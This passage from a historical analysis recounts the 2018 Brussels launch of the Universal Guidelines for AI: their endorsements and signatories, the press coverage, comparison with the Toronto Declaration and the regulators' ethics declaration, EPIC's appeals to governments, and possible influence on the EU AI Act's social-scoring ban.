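The most valuable endorsement came from Buttarelli, the conference's host. EPIC announced on 23 October that he had endorsed the Guidelines at the symposium that day. He was not on the programme, so he presumably came as an additional guest. EPIC did not quote him, and neither its longer report on the week nor the Dukakis Institute's report mentions his endorsement.

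His own statements are more reserved. In his speech the next morning, he praised the "historic document" on AI that the commissioners had adopted, but did not mention the Guidelines. A little later, in a blog post titled *What do we learn from Machine Learning?*, Buttarelli wrote that the twelve principles "extend and complement" those of the commissioners' declaration. This is friendly and implies that the Guidelines added something the regulators had left out, but it is not an explicit endorsement.

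His name is also on the surviving list of signatories, with his office beside it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy later wrote that the Guidelines had his "support and endorsement", but Rotenberg founded that group, so it is not an independent source. He very probably did endorse the Guidelines, because EPIC publicly reported it the same day, and a false report would have risked an embarrassing correction from a regulator whose goodwill EPIC needed.

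It is less clear whether Buttarelli endorsed the Guidelines personally or on behalf of his institution. The EDPS notice on the ICDPPC website ruled out any endorsement of side events but left him free to speak for himself. "European Data Protection Supervisor" is the title of both the person and the institution, so the list does not show which of them signed. The safest description is that Buttarelli supported the Guidelines personally while in office.

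Allen endorsed the Guidelines the next day, but EPIC gave two accounts of where. Its report on the week says that she did so during her keynote to the commissioners. EPIC's *Professor Allen Backs AI Universal Guidelines at Press Event in Brussels* (2018) says that she backed them at a press conference organised by the EDPS, where she singled out fairness, transparency and accountability as foundational and called American privacy law "outdated". ICDPPC's *EDPS welcomes delegates to Brussels for 40th International Conference of Data Protection* (2018) confirms that the press conference was on the official schedule, from 12:30 to 13:15 on 24 October in a room opposite the chamber, with Buttarelli and Denham among the speakers.

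Allen may have done both. Either way, EPIC did not mention in its notice about the press event that she was on its board. Her backing publicised the Guidelines to journalists, but she was a board member supporting her own organisation's project.

### The signatures

On the day of the launch, EPIC repeated the totals from its advance notice, more than 150 experts and 40 organisations. Two days later, EPIC wrote that over 200 individuals and 50 organisations had signed "since the public release". These are almost certainly running totals rather than new signatures, because EPIC gave an intermediate figure of more than 220 experts and NGOs in its notice about the press conference. The increase was therefore about 60.

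EPIC named three signatories in its announcement: the American Association for the Advancement of Science, BEUC and Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion and human rights advocate. The first two are large, influential organisations that were already involved in the project. The association had joined EPIC in leading the July petition to the White House, and BEUC's competition officer was on the programme. The memorandum's reference list includes Kasparov's book on machine intelligence and books by two other signatories, Cathy O'Neil and Frank Pasquale.

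The list that the Center for AI and Digital Policy republished in 2023 has more signatories than any of these totals, with about 330 individuals and 75 organisations under the heading 2018. It is cumulative and gives no dates, so it does not show who had signed by the day of the launch. Anyone could sign. CSISAC had invited both individuals and organisations on 17 October, and after the launch EPIC appealed to experts "from every discipline".

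Nobody seems to have checked the entries carefully. John Podesta, the founder of an American think tank, appears twice, once as a professor, and at least two other people are also listed twice. One "organisation" in Fiji is called Nn3rBi4GwJMRk. One woman is listed under Afghanistan and her company under Canada, perhaps because Afghanistan comes first in most online menus of countries. Such mistakes make the count of countries a little doubtful too. Mexico's education ministry is also listed, but an employee probably filled in the form, since EPIC would surely have publicised a national ministry's support.

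Errors like these affect a small share of the names. The list also includes the computer scientists Terry Winograd and Ben Shneiderman, the security specialist Bruce Schneier, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and dozens of professors of privacy law. The Guidelines had wide support among academics and consumer groups, especially in the United States and Europe. About a third of the organisations are American, and none is a large company that was developing AI.

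Several people and groups closer to the event are also missing from the list. Jelinek, Denham, Dixon and Bertoni all spoke at the symposium but are not listed, and Buttarelli seems to be the only head of a data protection authority who is. The list includes Privacy International and Derechos Digitales but not Access Now, which supplied two of the ten organisers. Cynthia Dwork, who had questioned two of the principles a week before the launch, is not listed either.

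A regulator may have to avoid signing a campaign group's document, and an NGO may need its board's approval first, so these gaps are not evidence of disagreement. Even Rotenberg is not on the list of individuals.

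## How did the press report the launch, and what competed with it?

The launch received little press coverage. Packt Hub, a news site for software developers, reported it the same day. A week later the British site Think Digital Partners published Flood's *New ethical guidelines for responsible use of AI urged on government* (2018). OpenGov Asia, which covers government technology in Asia, ran an undated article that mentions EPIC's approach to the National Science Foundation (NSF), so it probably appeared after 26 October. General web searches found no report by a major news organisation, though they could easily have missed one in a print archive or behind a paywall.

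All three writers followed the organisers' documents closely and quoted neither critics nor anyone at the symposium, so they probably worked from the website. Their articles add nothing to what we know about the afternoon, but they give us sources besides the organisers for the claim that the text came out in late October.

Flood stayed closest to the original text, reprinting all twelve principles almost word for word. He also drew his opening sentence from the preamble, but attributed its complaint about opaque decisions to "a pressure group", which was about as sceptical as the coverage got.

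Packt Hub also drew on the explanatory memorandum, which helped its readers understand the limits of the right to a human determination. But it called all twelve principles new, whereas The Public Voice had described several as "well-established" and claimed novelty only for others. Packt Hub made a worse mistake about transparency when it wrote that "all individuals involved in a particular AI project" should have access to the logic behind a decision. The Guidelines give that right to the people the decision is about. Under Packt Hub's version, if a bank used an AI system to refuse a loan, the engineers would have access to the logic but the applicant would not.

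OpenGov Asia reported the novelty claim correctly but wrote that individuals have the right "to make the final determination", which implies that people could decide their own cases, such as loan applications. The mistake is understandable, since the principle calls for a determination "made by a person" without specifying which person. The article also weakened the ban on unitary scoring by saying that governments "should avoid" it.

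Some signatories published their own notices. The one by Homo Digitalis (2018), a Greek digital rights group, consists largely of EPIC's sentences and links. It describes the symposium as "part of" the commissioners' conference, and Packt Hub and OpenGov Asia also place the announcement at the conference. None of the three mentions that the symposium was only a side event.

EPIC's notices before and on the day of the launch both called the Guidelines "the first human rights framework for AI" in their opening sentence, but none of the three articles repeated the phrase, and neither did Homo Digitalis's notice.

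### The "first human rights framework for AI"

EPIC (2018) used the phrase again in a November notice, where it reported that Rotenberg had urged the OECD's member countries to endorse the Guidelines. Three years later, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg used nearly the same words.

The Universal Guidelines competed with the Toronto Declaration, which Amnesty International and Access Now launched on 16 May 2018 at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, according to Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018). Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation had already endorsed it. By August, two months before the Brussels launch, a commentary on the Declaration was already using the title "New human rights principles on artificial intelligence", as excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Toronto Declaration aims to put human rights front & centre* (2018).

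EPIC's best defence is still the difference in scope. The Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, lists privacy, free expression and other rights that AI may harm, but does not set rules for each. It has no equivalent to the Guidelines' separate duties on cybersecurity or on machines that control physical devices.

The Toronto Declaration fits the description "human rights framework" better than the Guidelines do. It sets out the duties of states under international law, then the responsibility of companies to look for and prevent abuses, and finally victims' right to a remedy. The Guidelines name the protection of human rights as an aim, but they cite no treaty and include no general right to a remedy. Amnesty and Access Now also wrote that many of the Declaration's norms apply equally to AI in general. They had already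 told companies not to deploy a system if the risk of rights violations is too high or impossible to mitigate, which is close to what EPIC's memorandum says about assessment.

On 23 October, the day of the launch, the commissioners adopted another rival to EPIC's guidelines, a Declaration that presents its principles as values "to preserve human rights in the development of artificial intelligence".

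The Toronto Declaration concentrates on discrimination and the commissioners' Declaration came from regulators, so the Guidelines could still have been the first broad human rights framework for AI from civil society.

### The regulators' own declaration

The specialist press gave much more attention to the regulators' text. Bloomberg Law's *Data Protection Authorities Endorse Fairness, Transparency in AI* (2018) has a time stamp equivalent to 16:49 in Brussels on 23 October, when the symposium's second panel should still have been in progress. Its opening paragraphs do not mention The Public Voice, but they call the regulators' principles "guidelines", so anyone who heard that week about new AI guidelines from Brussels could easily have confused the two documents.

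IAPP, the professional association for people who work in privacy, ran a short notice about the Declaration and the working group that the Declaration set up. *Time has come to have a code of ethics for digital world*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, covers the Declaration in one paragraph and does not mention the Guidelines.

These reports also contained mistakes. Bloomberg Law reported that the regulators wanted developers to "reveal their algorithms to users", while the Declaration refers more vaguely to promoting "algorithmic transparency". Digital Watch's *Data protection and privacy commissioners adopt declaration on ethics and AI* attributes the adoption to authorities from "over 15 countries", which is probably a count of the sponsors. The whole conference, which had 119 member authorities by EPIC's count, adopted the text.

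The ICDPPC's *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is several pages long. The French and Italian authorities wrote it with the EDPS, and fourteen other authorities co-sponsored it. The table compares it with the Guidelines.

| Subject | The commissioners' Declaration | The Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Six principles, each with several sub-points | Twelve principles of one or two sentences |
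| Next step | Permanent working group and public consultation | Call for signatures |
| Automated decisions | Right to avoid a fully automated decision where the law provides it, otherwise to challenge it | Right to a final determination by a person |
| Reuse of data | Use should not be incompatible with the original purpose | No rule |
| Effects on groups and society | Developers and users of AI should consider them | No rule |
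| Disclosure | People should know when they are dealing with an AI system | The public must know which institution is responsible |
| Scoring by governments | No rule | Prohibited |
| Loss of control | Information should enable "overall human control" | Duty to shut the system down |

The last two rows show The Public Voice's clearest additions. The regulators recognised a need for "boundaries on certain uses" of AI but did not name any use that should be prohibited. They wanted people to keep control of AI systems but did not specify what an institution must do once people lose it. This supports Buttarelli's comment that the Guidelines extended the regulators' principles.

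The Guidelines' lack of a rule on reusing data is embarrassing because the drafters had removed one from their own text that was stricter than the regulators' version. The regulators' rule, also found in the GDPR, permits new uses of data that are compatible with the original use. The GDPR generally treats scientific research as compatible, with safeguards, so if the drafters were worried about researchers, this rule could have met most of that concern.

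The Declaration's wording is vaguer. Many of its sub-points recommend "promoting" or "investing in" something, whereas nearly every Guideline contains a "must", a "shall" or a right. A campaign group can write a flat prohibition more easily than a conference that needs the agreement of authorities from many legal systems. But the Declaration shows how regulators intended to think about AI when using their existing legal powers to investigate institutions and, in many countries, fine them. The regulators' working group also had to report back regularly, while the Guidelines depended on whatever time EPIC and its allies could give them.

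The Public Voice asked for public comments on a draft before finalizing its text, while the regulators adopted theirs and then opened it for consultation.

There was a large overlap between the Declaration's sponsors and the symposium's speakers. The Public Voice had put the heads of five data protection authorities on its programme, and four of those authorities had written or co-sponsored the Declaration:

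- **France:** the CNIL was one of the three authors. Its president, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, was on the programme.
- **Argentina, Ireland and the United Kingdom:** all three were co-sponsors, and Eduardo Bertoni, Helen Dixon and Elizabeth Denham all took part in the panels.

Only Andrea Jelinek's Austrian authority is missing from the list of sponsors. Buttarelli, who endorsed the Guidelines at the symposium, led another of the authorities that wrote the Declaration. The organisers had therefore attracted the regulators who cared most about AI, but these regulators also had the least need for someone else's principles, which may be one reason so few of them signed the Guidelines. In his blog post welcoming the Guidelines, Buttarelli called the Declaration "a forceful intervention" and listed all six of its principles. He gave the Guidelines two sentences and described none of their principles.

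### Tim Cook, Brexit and beards

The general press was interested in Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who spoke in the European Parliament on the morning of 24 October. Reuters reported his warning that companies were turning customer data into a weapon "with military efficiency", in a story the South China Morning Post published as *‘This is surveillance’: Apple boss takes aim at ‘weaponisation’ of customer data* (2018). Criticism of other Silicon Valley companies by the head of one of the world's largest companies was more newsworthy than any set of principles.

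Cook called for a comprehensive American privacy law like the GDPR. In *Apple CEO Tim Cook Slams Tech’s ‘Data Industrial Complex’ Again*, Meyer (2018) found this less controversial than it sounded, because Apple, Google, Amazon and Twitter had all asked for a national law the month before. The dispute was over what such a law would contain.

EPIC had little reason to resent the competition from Tim Cook's speech. It published its own notice on the speech, *Tim Cook Calls for "Comprehensive" Federal Privacy Law* (2018), and reminded readers that it had given Cook its Champion of Freedom award in 2015. People at EPIC also wanted a stronger federal privacy law.

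The EDPS press conference that day, where Anita Allen backed the Guidelines, was probably their best chance to reach reporters. Agence Europe reported from a press conference with Denham, most likely the same one, but its article covered her answer to a question about data transfers after Brexit.

Other side events drew attention too. *When Data Ethics Reached The Global Agenda* (2018), a report by DataEthics, a Danish group that sent four people to the conference, begins with Facebook's event, where guests competed with an AI system at describing faces. DataEthics also reported that Cook held a cocktail party in the Apple Store on the day of the launch, the day before his speech. Guests queued to spend three or four minutes with him.

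DataEthics mentioned the regulators' Declaration but not the Guidelines, and wrote that "no concrete definition or guidelines of digital ethics were launched". The group was presumably referring to the main conference, and to ethics in general rather than AI. Yet DataEthics.eu is on the list of organisations that endorsed the Guidelines in 2018, though the list does not show when it signed. The same report describes a workshop whose participants asked for a "killswitch" to stop AI from running amok, which the Guidelines already had a rule for.

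### EPIC takes the text to governments

The press gave the Guidelines little coverage, so EPIC took them directly to officials. Its submission to the NSF on 26 October was the first substantial attempt to use them. EPIC argued that the Guidelines "directly address" all seven strategies in the government's 2016 plan for AI research.

Much of the argument concerned fairness. EPIC cited the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime. ProPublica had found that the program overestimated reoffending by black defendants and underestimated it by white defendants. EPIC also warned that a system that works well on one population may fail on another, and said its operators should then test it again and, if necessary, recalibrate it or shut it down.

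EPIC also wrote that ethical AI systems "can and should cost more" than others and therefore deserve public investment. This was a clever argument to make to a funding agency, but in making it EPIC conceded to companies that the principles would be expensive to follow.

In the same document, EPIC restated the right to transparency more broadly than in the text it had released three days earlier. The original gives people access to "the factors, the logic, and techniques" behind a decision. EPIC's version for the NSF added the data and the "human agents" involved. EPIC may have meant this only as an explanation, but the broader wording would require a bank, for example, to disclose quite a lot more.

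EPIC wanted the NSF to formally adopt the Guidelines and "promote and enforce" them across the funding, research and deployment of AI. The NSF could set conditions for its own grants, but it does not regulate the companies that deploy AI. In its public notice, EPIC presented the Guidelines as a basis for American AI policy in general.

Rotenberg appealed to the OECD in Paris in November, and the coalition appealed to the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. EPIC's *Public Voice Urges World Economic Forum to Adopt Universal Guidelines for AI* (2019) credits the Davos appeal to The Public Voice's Twitter handle, so it may have consisted largely of tweets, which would make it a much smaller effort than the NSF submission.

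Around the same time, EPIC began to identify its principles in other organizations' documents. In *European Commission Seeks Input on AI Policy*, EPIC wrote that the EU's draft ethics guidelines "reflect several principles" from the Universal Guidelines, which it described as promoting transparency, accuracy and fairness. Such principles were common in AI documents well before October 2018, so their presence in the EU's draft is little evidence of where its drafters got them.

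### Did the principles become law?

For the fifth anniversary in 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy announced that "many of the principles" had entered national law and international policy frameworks, but it did not name the laws. The claim is probably true if it means only that laws now contain similar rules, especially as some of the principles were already law in 2018. That similarity does not show whether legislators took anything from the Guidelines.

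Social scoring is a good test because the guidelines' ban on it was one of their more distinctive principles, and the EU now has a ban too. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The EU ban has applied since February 2025.

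The two bans only partly overlap. The Guidelines prohibit a national government from keeping a general-purpose score at all, while this part of the Act applies only if the government acts on the score. The Guidelines' ban does not cover companies or city governments, but a company that rated tenants by their social media posts and then refused them flats could violate the Act. The organisers had left private scoring to competition and regulation, whereas the EU's legislators banned the harmful kinds.

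The European Commission's original proposal of 2021 is a closer match to the Guidelines. Its ban covered only public authorities and those acting for them, and its recitals referred to social scoring "for general purpose", which is very close to the Guidelines' wording. The final Act dropped that phrase and extended the ban to private companies. The reasoning is also similar. The memorandum's objection was to a score that fixes outcomes "across multiple domains of human activity", and the Act aims to prevent data from one part of life causing harm in another.

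But the similarity could have other explanations. The Commission's own ethics advisers had already condemned social scoring before the Brussels launch. China's social credit system was also a well-known example by then, and could have led both sets of drafters to the same idea. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg, discussing the proposal in 2021, were "especially pleased" to see the ban but did not take credit for it. Neither their article nor the 2023 announcement mentions good evidence of influence, such as a Commission working paper or a parliamentary amendment that cites the Guidelines.
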